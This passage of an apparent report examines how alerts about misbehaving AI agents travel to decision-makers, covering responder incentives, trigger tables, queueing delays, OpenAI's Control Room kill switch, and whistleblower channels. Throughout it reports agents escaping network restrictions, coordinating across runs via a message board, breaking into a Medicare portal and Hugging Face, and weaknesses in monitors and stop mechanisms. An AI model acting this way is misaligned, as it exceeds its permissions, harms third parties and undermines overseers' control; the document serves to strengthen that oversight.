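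Caution about calling the police is reasonable, because many people write violent things to a chatbot and never hurt anyone, and a visit from armed officers can itself be dangerous. The decision also looks much easier now than it did in June 2025. These reasons support a high bar for calling the police, but they don't justify closing the file.

### Why people hold alerts back

OpenAI has not explained why nobody passed the news about the message board any further, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone hid it. People can fail to pass on a warning without meaning to conceal it.

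Alerts can weaken as they move up a chain, partly because most people dislike delivering bad news. *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (Rosen and Tesser, 1970) found that students were more likely to pass on a message in full when it was good news than when it was bad. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum". An employee who has to tell a manager that an important test should stop has more to lose than those students, who had no boss to fear and had not caused the bad news. The employee may still report the problem, but in softer words. "Agents are getting around the network restrictions" can become "we saw some odd traffic from the test and are keeping an eye on it". After two or three such retellings, a manager may see no need for a decision.

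People can also stop seeing a problem as news. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damaged seals in the booster rockets after shuttle flights. Those flights had all returned safely, so each case made the next seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

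Staff at an AI developer face much the same pressure. Models often cheat on their tasks, usually in simple ways such as finding the answer on a public website, and the cheating rarely does any harm outside the test. Someone who has seen a hundred such cases may treat the next one as routine, even if the agent has got through a security barrier. A serious case is even harder to recognize in a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to attack computers. This may be why the responders on 27 June let the test continue, though OpenAI has not confirmed it.

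The economist Jean Tirole explained a more deliberate kind of silence in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), using a model with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The owner sees how much the worker produces, but can't tell whether a good result came from hard work or an easy job. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the job was easy. The supervisor can't forge this proof, but can hide it and claim to have found nothing. A worker with an easy job gains when the supervisor hides the proof, because the owner then pays as if the job might have been hard. The worker can offer the supervisor part of this gain in return for silence.

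The supervisor stays silent if silence pays more than reporting, so the owner has to make a report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker could offer for hiding it. This makes supervision more expensive than it looks, since the owner must pay for the supervisor's honesty as well as for the work.

Bribes are unlikely between an on-call responder and a research team, but favours and goodwill can have a similar effect. The team wants its run to finish, and the responder has to work with the team next week. The following example extends Tirole's idea with numbers that are not part of his model. Suppose a responder thinks there is a 10% chance that an alert is real. The responder loses 3 points in annoyed colleagues and lost time for escalating a false alarm, and gains 5 points for escalating a real one. Dismissing a real alert loses the responder 50 points, but only if someone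 later traces the mistake to them, which happens 20% of the time.

- Escalating is worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.2 points on average.
- Dismissing is worth −0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = −1 point.

The responder does better by dismissing the alert, although a 10% chance of a serious incident would clearly justify a second look. If the company always traced mistakes, the responder would lose an average of 5 points by dismissing and would therefore escalate. Reducing the penalty for a false alarm from 3 points to 1 would also lead the responder to escalate, because the average loss from escalating would then be only 0.4 points.

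Reducing the consequences of false alarms for responders is probably the better of the two options. If the company relies on tracing mistakes, responders have a reason to keep poor records. If it pays for each escalation, responders can easily escalate weak cases to collect the reward, whereas Tirole's supervisor can't invent evidence. A manager can reduce the consequences of a false alarm without paying anyone, for example by thanking people for reasonable ones and by not letting a research team complain about a responder who paused its run in good faith.

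### Keeping alerts moving

A company can arrange the chain so that fewer alerts depend on one person's willingness to pass them on, even though it can't remove all of these pressures.

**Written triggers** list the events that a responder must escalate, whatever the responder thinks of them. OpenAI is developing such a list for signs of misalignment. According to its incident report, the list will include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents in separate runs. Either trigger could have caused the late May sighting to be escalated. The company also plans to specify which teams must take part, who may pause an activity, and who may approve restarting it, and this last rule would have mattered on 7 July.

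Triggers work best when they describe something a responder can observe. "The agent reached the internet without permission" leaves less room for argument than "the agent poses a serious risk". A simple scheme for the invented company might look like this:

| Level | Any one of these is enough | Who hears of it, and how fast | Who may close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent gets past a security barrier; monitoring or alerting stops working or becomes weaker | Responder within 15 minutes at any hour, head of safety within the hour | Two people, one of them from outside the team that runs the agent |
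| 2 | An agent tries to get past a barrier and fails; agents in separate runs exchange messages | Responder during the same shift, head of investigations the same day | The responder, with a second person checking dismissals |
| 3 | An agent cheats in a familiar way without exceeding its permissions | Responder on the next working day | The responder alone |

Another rule could move an alert up one level if the same kind has occurred three times in a week. Repetition would then make a problem more visible, whereas in Vaughan's account it made the damage seem normal. The rule would also create more work, so the company should test the whole scheme on a few weeks of old alerts before it wakes anyone up.

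No list of triggers covers everything, and the Tumbler Ridge threshold is a warning that people can also treat a written rule as a reason to do nothing. The triggers should therefore set a minimum, and responders should be free to escalate any case that worries them, even if it meets none of the triggers.

The scheme lets one person stop a session or escalate it, but requires two to close a serious alert. In the invented company, responders dismiss about 97 alerts a day, including 1.6 real ones. If a second person reread all of them and recognised half of the real ones, the company would act on 6.6 harmful sessions a day instead of 5.8. This would take 16 hours a day at ten minutes per alert. Rereading only the dismissals among the 20 serious alerts would take less than two and a half hours and raise the number of sessions acted on to about 6.4, assuming that responders dismiss real and false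 alerts in that group at the same rates as they do overall.

If possible, the second person should come from a different shift or team. OpenAI refers to its on-call staff of 27 June in the plural, so more than one person may already have agreed that the test could continue. Two security engineers with the same idea of what a hacking test looks like are likely to make the same mistake. An alignment researcher might have been more interested in why the agents were talking to each other.

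Each layer should send the original transcript and logs along with its summary, and mark the passages it relied on so that the next person can check them in a few minutes. A head of safety with a dozen cases to decide needs a short summary, but every summary leaves something out. If each summary has a 10% chance of dropping the decisive detail, a case that is summarized three times keeps that detail only 73% of the time.

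The file should also include earlier alerts about the same system or model. On 5 July, a link to the 27 June case would have shown the leaders the message board, even if nobody had thought to mention it. Software can attach such links automatically. Automatic links also weaken the supervisor's incentive to hide a finding in Tirole's model, because hiding it gains the supervisor little if the owner will receive the evidence anyway.

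The company has to limit who can open full files, because the transcripts may contain customers' private messages or details of unreleased models. Senior staff will read only a small part of what they receive, so the summary should begin with the decision the sender wants and the deadline for it, followed by any disagreement among the people who handled the case. Dissenting opinions are easily lost as a case moves up, and they may be the best sign that the case needs a closer look.

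## Reaching someone with the power to stop the system

A clear summary with a deadline at the top achieves nothing if the head of safety doesn't open it in time. The sender usually sees only silence, which can have at least four causes:

- *Nobody is on duty.* The head of safety is asleep or on a plane, and nobody else has the authority to decide. OpenAI accepts a similar gap lower down, since most of its traffic can page responders only during working hours.
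- *The head of safety has too many cases.* They are at their desk, but the new case is behind 20 others.
- *The message went to the wrong address*, such as that of somebody who has changed jobs, or an inbox that nobody checks at night.
- *A subordinate is holding it back.* Senior people need deputies and assistants who decide what deserves their attention, but they can't correct this filter if they don't know what it removes.

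Hiring more people solves the first problem and possibly the second, but it doesn't help when a message goes to the wrong inbox. Reminders may help with a forgotten case, but they add to an overloaded person's work. An organisation should identify the cause before choosing a remedy.

### When the queue outgrows the day

In the invented company, responders escalate about 11.5 cases a day to the head of safety, 6.5 of them real. Suppose each takes an hour to decide. A head of safety who works eight hours a day, seven days a week, falls behind by 3.5 cases a day. After four weeks the backlog is 98 cases, and a new case waits more than 12 days. The first section's table assumed that the head of safety acts on 90% of the harmful sessions they receive, but decisions made 12 days late should hardly count toward that 90%.

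With round-the-clock cover, the company can decide 24 cases a day, so the queue no longer grows without end. Cases still wait, because they arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a case's arrival to the decision:

1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of cases the person on duty could decide per hour if always busy. Here it is 1, and the arrival rate is 11.5/24 ≈ 0.48 cases per hour, so the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(1 − 0.48) ≈ 1.9 hours, including the hour of work. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, handling times vary widely, and one person at a time takes the cases in order.

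| Cases per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 1.3 hours |
| 12 | 50% | 2 hours |
| 18 | 75% | 4 hours |
| 21.6 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 22.8 | 95% | 20 hours |

Going from 50% to 90% load means 80% more cases but five times the delay. Idle hours keep delays short, though a manager who sees somebody busy only half the time may think the company is wasting money. Real delays are probably longer than those in the table, because one misbehaving model can set off many alerts at once.

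An assistant could screen cases instead, but delays could still be long. If the assistant passes on 90% of the real cases and 40% of the false ones, a head of safety who can decide eight cases a day receives 7.8. That uses about 98% of capacity, and the formula then gives an average delay of roughly 50 working hours, or more than six working days. The assistant would also hold back a real case on about two days in every three.

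Splitting the decision works better. The person on duty first spends five minutes deciding whether to stop the session, interrupting other work if necessary, and does the full review later. With round-the-clock cover, that first decision takes just over five minutes on average. About one case in 300 takes longer than half an hour, compared with about three-quarters of cases without the split. A five-minute judgement will be wrong more often, so this suits sessions that can be restarted without much loss.

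### The email to Services Australia

In an Australian case from 2026, a neglected inbox caused some of the delay, but the delays before and after it were longer. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal that provides statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

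| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI has a record of the break-in | By 12 August | About 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| The agency's security team finds the email | 11 September | 1.5 |
| The team confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | About 3.5 |
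| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | Nine days after the email | About 4 |

OpenAI had written to an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and the team found it at 2.12 on Friday afternoon, during what the agency called a daily sweep. Thursday's sweep must have missed it or not taken place. The agency also runs a security operations centre with staff on duty at all hours who could have dealt with the message, but they didn't receive it.

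The inbox accounts for only a day and a half of the roughly 92 days. More than half of that time passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. The company then took four weeks to tell the agency. After the agency found the email, its staff spent several days checking the claim. On Monday the agency's security chief told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability", but the news didn't reach the Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute until the end of that week.

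OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, similarly told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Waiting for more facts is also a form of screening, and the delays add up when each person waits to be sure before telling the next. A first notice can instead state what the sender knows, what is still uncertain, and when the next message will come.

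Kwon apologised at the hearing on 6 October and called the response "not good enough". He said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information, and send regular updates (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). It would also use several channels, so that more than one part of a government hears of an incident. The company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's delayed email.

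At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company would have told the government within days or sooner. It could only do so after noticing the problem. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* mentions a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July, which went undetected for 72 days.

Faster notices will also add to inboxes that are already filling up. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) says companies are getting more unsolicited reports from outside researchers because AI tools find security flaws so quickly. It advises every company to publish a policy with defined reporting channels. An organisation such as Services Australia could give AI developers a separate address that pages its operations centre, and the developer could telephone if no person has replied within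 a few hours.

### What hospitals learned from rapid response teams

Hospitals have tried to solve the problem of senior staff who can't be reached by setting up *rapid response teams*. A nurse on an ordinary ward who sees certain warning signs in a patient, such as very low blood pressure, can call a team with intensive-care skills without first finding the patient's own doctor. Under Martha's Rule, families in England can also ask for a review by such a team.

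The largest early test was the MERIT trial in 23 Australian hospitals, published in 2005 as *Introduction of the Medical Emergency Team (MET) System*. Twelve hospitals introduced a team and 11 carried on as before. Hospitals with a team had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

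One likely reason is that staff often did not call the team. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%, even though it was on duty and nurses had permission to call it. The missed calls may not be the whole explanation, because the hospitals without teams also improved during the trial.

Researchers have since tested software that uses patients' records to raise the alarm, with mixed results. In a trial with 571 patients, Kollef and colleagues (2014) sent automatic alerts straight to a rapid response team. Deaths and transfers to intensive care did not fall, although patients went home about a day earlier. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied a system in 19 Californian hospitals that sent alerts to remote nurses, who reviewed the records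 and contacted the hospital's team when necessary. Patients whose risk score crossed the threshold were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients without the system. The hospitals adopted it at different times, without random assignment, so other improvements may explain part of the gain.

MERIT gives AI developers reason to doubt that permission to call the head of safety is enough. Software can send the page whenever an alert meets a written trigger, without waiting for a busy responder to decide whether it is worth sending. The Californian design also put someone with time to think between the alarm and the team. That may be why it did better than the direct alerts, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

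### A run that continued after a person had answered

The first section described a case from 20 September as the best evidence for OpenAI's chain. An agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post when it got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitors flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing it three minutes later.

The run still continued until somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports (in Romanian). Nearly all of that delay came after someone had opened the alert. The run should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to OpenAI, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

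An automatic stop that fails silently can be worse than none, because a responder who expects it may take its absence as a sign that the case isn't serious, or assume that the machinery is already dealing with it. If this alert had the highest priority, the run should have stopped well over an hour earlier under the 30-minute limit in OpenAI's August rule. The alert may have had a lower priority, since Mediafax also reports that the monitors rated some similar cases as less severe than OpenAI expected. Some alerts classed an agent as contained because it had not found its answer, even though it had contacted outside services.

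The August rule may also be poorly worded. OpenAI pages the safety, security and research teams, and "those teams" are expected to pause the activity. The three teams have different knowledge, but the published rule doesn't make any one person responsible for acting, so each team can wait for another, much as the students did in the seizure experiment.

### Receipts, deputies and time limits

The invented company could give each serious alert a fixed timetable. The times are only examples.

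| Minutes after the alert | What happens if the session is still running |
|---|---|
| 0 | Software pages the responder on duty, who must accept the case by name |
| 5 | If nobody has accepted, software pages a second responder |
| 15 | If nobody has decided, software pages the head of safety or the deputy on duty |
| 30 | If nobody has decided, software stops the session |
| 31 | Software tells everyone involved whether the stop worked; if it failed, the responder stops the session by another method |

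*Acknowledged receipt* takes the least effort of these measures. A person has to accept the case, because an automatic delivery notice only shows that a message reached a phone. The timer should then keep running until someone records a decision, because a person acknowledged OpenAI's September alert while the run continued. Acknowledging each alert takes a few seconds, and the automated reminders cause some irritation.

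A deputy can step in when the head of safety is unavailable, provided the deputy also has the power to stop the system. But both may be unreachable at once if they attend the same conference or lose service in the same network failure, so they should not travel together or depend on the same phone system.

Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than one person and a deputy. If each person works 40 hours, it takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness. That is expensive, and a chief executive may hesitate to let five people halt the company's most important project. A compromise is to let each of them stop anything for up to 12 hours, after which the head of safety must confirm the decision or allow the work to restart.

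The time limit should depend on how quickly the system could do harm, even if staff would prefer a longer one. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours after their first escape, so a half-hour limit would have left plenty of time. But in September, the agent reached the outside chatbot 15 minutes before the alert. Participants in a US government workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Where that is likely, the software has to stop the session before a person reviews it.

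### Making it easy to stop and harder to restart

A *default action* is what happens automatically if nobody answers in time. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* addresses default actions and lists ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test highly capable agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published it on 16 October 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the US government's term for AI.

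According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend shutdown policies for when an agent does something unintended, a control fails, or a monitor stops working or is tampered with. An automatic stop is particularly useful when a monitor fails, because a broken monitor sends no alerts, just like a working one when nothing is wrong. Before agents restart, operators should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the level of risk before work starts or resumes.

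National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that the practices include severity scoring, drills and channels for outsiders to report problems. The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that break the operator's limits. They exclude actions that an attacker caused, for example by planting instructions in text the agent reads. This distinction is useful for a later investigation but unsuitable for a stop rule, because a responder with half an hour often can't tell who or what prompted the agent.

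The TechRadar article criticises the practices for addressing only organisations that train, test or use such agents. They give no guidance on receiving a warning to an agency like Services Australia, which was doing none of these things when the agent broke in. The writer co-founded a security company and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the Medicare delays support the criticism.

Someone far below the head of safety can also have the power to stop an agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works on its own for long periods. When an agent seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it after looking more closely. No senior person needs to be available, and a false alarm delays the task by only a few minutes. However, the user wants the task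 finished and may have approved dozens of harmless requests that day, so they may resume the session without checking carefully. This arrangement suits mistakes that mainly affect the user. If the agent may have broken into someone else's system, a person with no stake in the task should decide whether it continues.

### OpenAI's Control Room

In November, OpenAI introduced the Control Room, which makes a stop order effective without relying on the program it is meant to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the procedure:

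1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, and the job gets an ID from the Control Room. If the job involves agents, it must have an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough to run.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with the Control Room whether the job may continue.
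4. After a stop order, the Control Room marks the job as terminated and the engine refuses its requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the engines briefly store recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. The company put the check in the inference engines because they share a small amount of uniform code, whereas researchers constantly change the code of their own jobs. A monitor can send the stop order without a person, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

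The system is also *fail-closed*, which means that if the Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines reject every request until it is running again. OpenAI applied this first to research on its most advanced models and planned to extend it to the rest within days. An agent that sabotaged the Control Room would cut off its own access to the model. The drawback is that an ordinary technical fault can halt everybody's research. Even a service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year.

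The 35 seconds cover only the last step. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging concerning activity, and gave the teams another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Even if everything works, an agent could continue for about an hour. The Control Room would have made the September stop quicker to carry out, but the reviewer would still have had to decide whether to order it.

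A program may also keep running after the Control Room cuts it off from the model, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. A script that an agent has already started could continue to copy files unless the sandbox blocks it. The Control Room covers only research, because OpenAI has separate systems for taking down models that customers use. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often the Control Room has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were mistakes.

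### False stops and late stops

Such figures would help, because a default action is only as good as the alerts that trigger it. Stopping a session while the alert waits for an answer is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *H* is the harm that stopping now would prevent compared with waiting for a person, and *C* is the cost of stopping a harmless session. In other words, *H* has to exceed *C* by at least the number of false alarms per real alert. The table applies this to the invented company. The serious alerts are the 20 a day from the previous section, six of which are real.

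| Alert is waiting for | Real per day | False per day | Stopping pays if *H* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investigator | 9 | 5,000 | about 560 × *C* |
| Responder, all alerts | 8.1 | 100 | about 12 × *C* |
| Responder, serious alerts only | 6 | 14 | about 2.3 × *C* |
| Head of safety | 6.5 | 5 | about 0.8 × *C* |

Stopping every session that the AI reviewer flags would interrupt about 5,000 harmless ones a day, which few companies would tolerate for long. But a case that reaches the head of safety is more likely real than not, so letting the session run because the head of safety is asleep makes sense only if a mistaken stop would do more damage than a real incident. In most coding sessions, a mistaken stop wouldn't do that much damage. Letting a session run while a serious alert waits for a responder doesn't make sense either, unless the harm at stake is small.

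Some sessions are dangerous to interrupt. An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database may leave the database unusable, and one stopped while controlling equipment may leave the equipment in an unsafe position. For such work, the default response could be to cut off outside network access and block new tasks, but let the agent finish its current step. The team that runs the agent should choose this default in advance, because the responder on duty at night may not know what a sudden stop would break.

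How much a responder stops also matters. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't see how far an AI incident extends may suspend far more than necessary. The Control Room's job IDs reduce this problem by letting a responder stop one job without stopping the others. Broad stops can cause long delays. After the September case, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days, The Tribune reports. A quicker stop might not have prevented the pause, because OpenAI's review found other agents that had got out in the same way.

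If anyone on duty can stop a session but only the head of safety can restart it, stopped sessions will pile up, because the 11.5 cases a day still exceed what one person can review in eight hours. This is usually better than a backlog of running sessions, since late decisions no longer give a harmful agent more time. But researchers with stalled projects will press for longer time limits or weaker triggers, and their complaints will be reasonable if most of the stops were mistakes. The company can relieve that pressure by letting deputies restart the less serious cases and by publishing internally how many stops turned out to be justified.

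## Giving staff and AI systems a way to report past their supervisor

Most of the routes described so far go through the supervisor of whoever noticed the problem. If that supervisor wrongly dismisses the warning, or caused the problem, the case can end there even when everyone higher up is on duty and willing to act. A *bypass channel* lets staff or AI systems report a problem without going through their supervisor. Its value depends on who may use it, who receives the report, what the receiver must do, and how the organisation protects the reporter.

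### The requests for pictures of *Columbia*

On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The launch film didn't show how bad the damage was, so engineers wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts three separate requests for such images between 17 and 21 January, none of which succeeded. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

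Requests were supposed to go through the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight. The engineers analysing the strike had received little guidance from those managers, so they sent their request through the engineering department at Johnson Space Center, where their own bosses worked. Shuttle managers thought it was something the engineers wanted, with no operational urgency. Meanwhile, another manager acted on the earlier requests by phoning a military contact other than the designated one, without permission from the team's chair, Linda Ham.

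On 22 January, Ham tried to find out who wanted the pictures. She asked several managers whether there was a "requirement" for them, and none knew of one, but she did not ask the engineers who were analysing the strike. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. The board found that managers had asked who was requesting the photos instead of assessing the request on its merits. The route was one reason for the cancellation. Some managers also doubted that the images would be sharp enough, although nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could do.

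The engineers then learned that they had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures. They couldn't do this without knowing how bad the damage was, which was why they wanted the pictures.

Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired their team, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day, a colleague in mission operations offered him a way around his supervisor by pursuing the images through her own department. Rocha declined because he believed the request would still need the support of the shuttle managers who had already refused it.

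A better channel might not have been enough. The engineers' own analysis concluded that the damage did not endanger the flight, and Rocha accepted this on 26 January. The analysis relied on a tool tested only on debris about one four-hundredth the size of the piece that hit the wing. Anyone reporting past the managers would have had to argue that nobody knew whether the wing was safe, which is a harder case to make than saying it was unsafe. The pictures could still have mattered. A later NASA study examined sending the shuttle *Atlantis* to rescue the crew and found that their supplies could have lasted until 15 February.

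### An authority with no schedule to keep

NASA already had safety staff who could have taken up the engineers' concern. They attended the meetings but raised few questions. When a safety manager at headquarters discussed the images with the agency's highest-ranking safety official, the official deferred to the shuttle managers.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed this silence partly to how the safety organisation was funded and structured. The organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources, and one safety chief had to give an "independent" assessment of his own activities.

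The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would decide what counted as an anomalous event and verify that a shuttle was ready for launch, and it alone could grant exceptions to technical standards. During *Columbia*'s flight, the managers who treated the foam strike as a maintenance problem were also responsible for the schedule. Under the board's proposal, the authority would have classified the strike without that conflict, and an engineer who disagreed with the managers could have gone to it.

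An AI developer could make a similar change by letting a body with no stake in a training run decide whether an agent's behaviour counts as an incident. If a hotline only forwarded complaints to the research managers, they would still be judging their own project, as in Rocha's case.

### How the US nuclear regulator handles disagreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal procedure for employees and contractors who disagree with its technical, legal or policy positions. An NRC poster distinguishes two routes, depending on whether the agency has already settled its position. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the times before and after a March 2026 reform.

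| Route | When it applies | Earlier time | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonconcurrence | Staff are still reviewing the position | 59 business days | 11–15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | The agency has established a position | Target of 135 business days, not always met | 11–21 business days |

When someone files a differing professional opinion, a panel examines the issue and reports to a senior manager. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case that began when an emergency generator exploded at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with only one of its two emergency generators. The owner asked to extend this to 21 days and then to 62, and NRC staff formally opposed the agency's approval. A review that took the old target of 135 business days, or 27 weeks, would have ended long after the 62 days.

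The procedure creates little work. Staff use the two routes at most about 10 times a year, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, of which 24 had led to a decision and one had been withdrawn. In a staff survey, 15% said they would be unwilling to use the procedure. The NRC found this encouraging, but it means about one employee in seven might stay silent even where a formal route exists. The survey asked about a hypothetical disagreement, and a real one would probably deter more people.

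The new targets are largely untested. Two pilot cases took an average of only 7.5 business days, but both were nonconcurrences, so they are weak evidence of how long disputes over settled positions will take. The time savings come partly from sensible changes, such as freeing reviewers from their other work. The NRC also now screens each case for safety significance and devotes fewer resources to those it ranks low. This is riskier, because the parties may disagree about the significance itself. *Columbia*'s managers, for example, would have ranked the foam strike low. Someone other than the manager whose decision is in dispute should therefore do the screening.

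### Legal protection for staff at AI companies

The California Legislature passed *California SB 53* (2025) in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The law bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a breach of the law's safety rules or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

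Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the reporter every month, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it, although the provision doesn't expressly forbid doing so. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that reporting was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

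The law has three gaps that matter for a supervision chain:

- It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who happens to notice agents exchanging notes may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.
- The threshold for danger is high. The OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in late May would have struggled to argue that it threatened 50 lives or $1 billion.
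- Directors may not see a report for three months, which is far too slow for an agent that is still running.

In the European Union, people can report directly to the regulator, the AI Office, which launched a whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool To Report AI Act Breaches*. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, people with a professional connection to a provider can report violations anonymously in any EU language. A secure inbox lets the office ask them questions without learning who they are. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those eligible, a wider group than is eligible in California.

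Legal protection against retaliation for these reports began only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), so anonymity was the main protection for the first eight months. Members of the public can use the European Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but it requires their names and contact details.

A bipartisan group of US senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. If Congress enacts it, the bill would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of security vulnerabilities as well as violations of law.

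Company policies go further in some respects. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, includes an anonymous hotline. In its scaling policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of that policy anonymously to the responsible officer, and a route to the board of directors for reports about that officer. But a company can rewrite such a policy, and an employee who relies on it may have no claim in court.

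Little public evidence shows how well these channels work. California's Attorney General must publish the first annual summary of reports in January 2027. It will cover only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so a complaint that stays inside a company might not appear in it. A low number of reports would also be hard to interpret, because staff might see few dangers or be afraid to report them. A company could learn more by asking its staff, as the NRC did, whether they would use the channel.

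### What AI systems may report, and to whom

AI systems can notice problems too, including misconduct by the people they work for. Two company documents describe what their models should then do.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to object in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. If someone with the necessary authority has approved a reporting channel for a type of concern, Claude may use it. Anthropic also wants Claude to tell the relevant people about dangerous, uncontrolled behaviour by any AI system, including itself, even if nobody has asked. Some Claude models inside Anthropic have a direct way to escalate concerns.

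For now, Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to rule out reporting severe human misconduct to outsiders without permission, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. Anthropic accepts that such a report could in principle be right once other options have failed, and that a model following this rule may sometimes do less than an exemplary human professional would. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has taken over its legitimate chain of authority, it should stop helping and become passive.

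The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is more restrictive in tone. It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, followed by instructions from developers and users. A model may politely push back against a request, but it must not adopt goals of its own, such as enforcing laws or morality, and the document lists whistleblowing as an example of such enforcement.

Neither document prevents a company from building a reporting channel for its monitors. A monitor that sends a dismissed case to a person the company has named is following instructions.

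### Whether an ignored monitor should be able to go higher

If a monitor flags an agent, the responder closes the case without reading it, and the agent carries on, the monitor may be the only part of the chain that still has reason to object.

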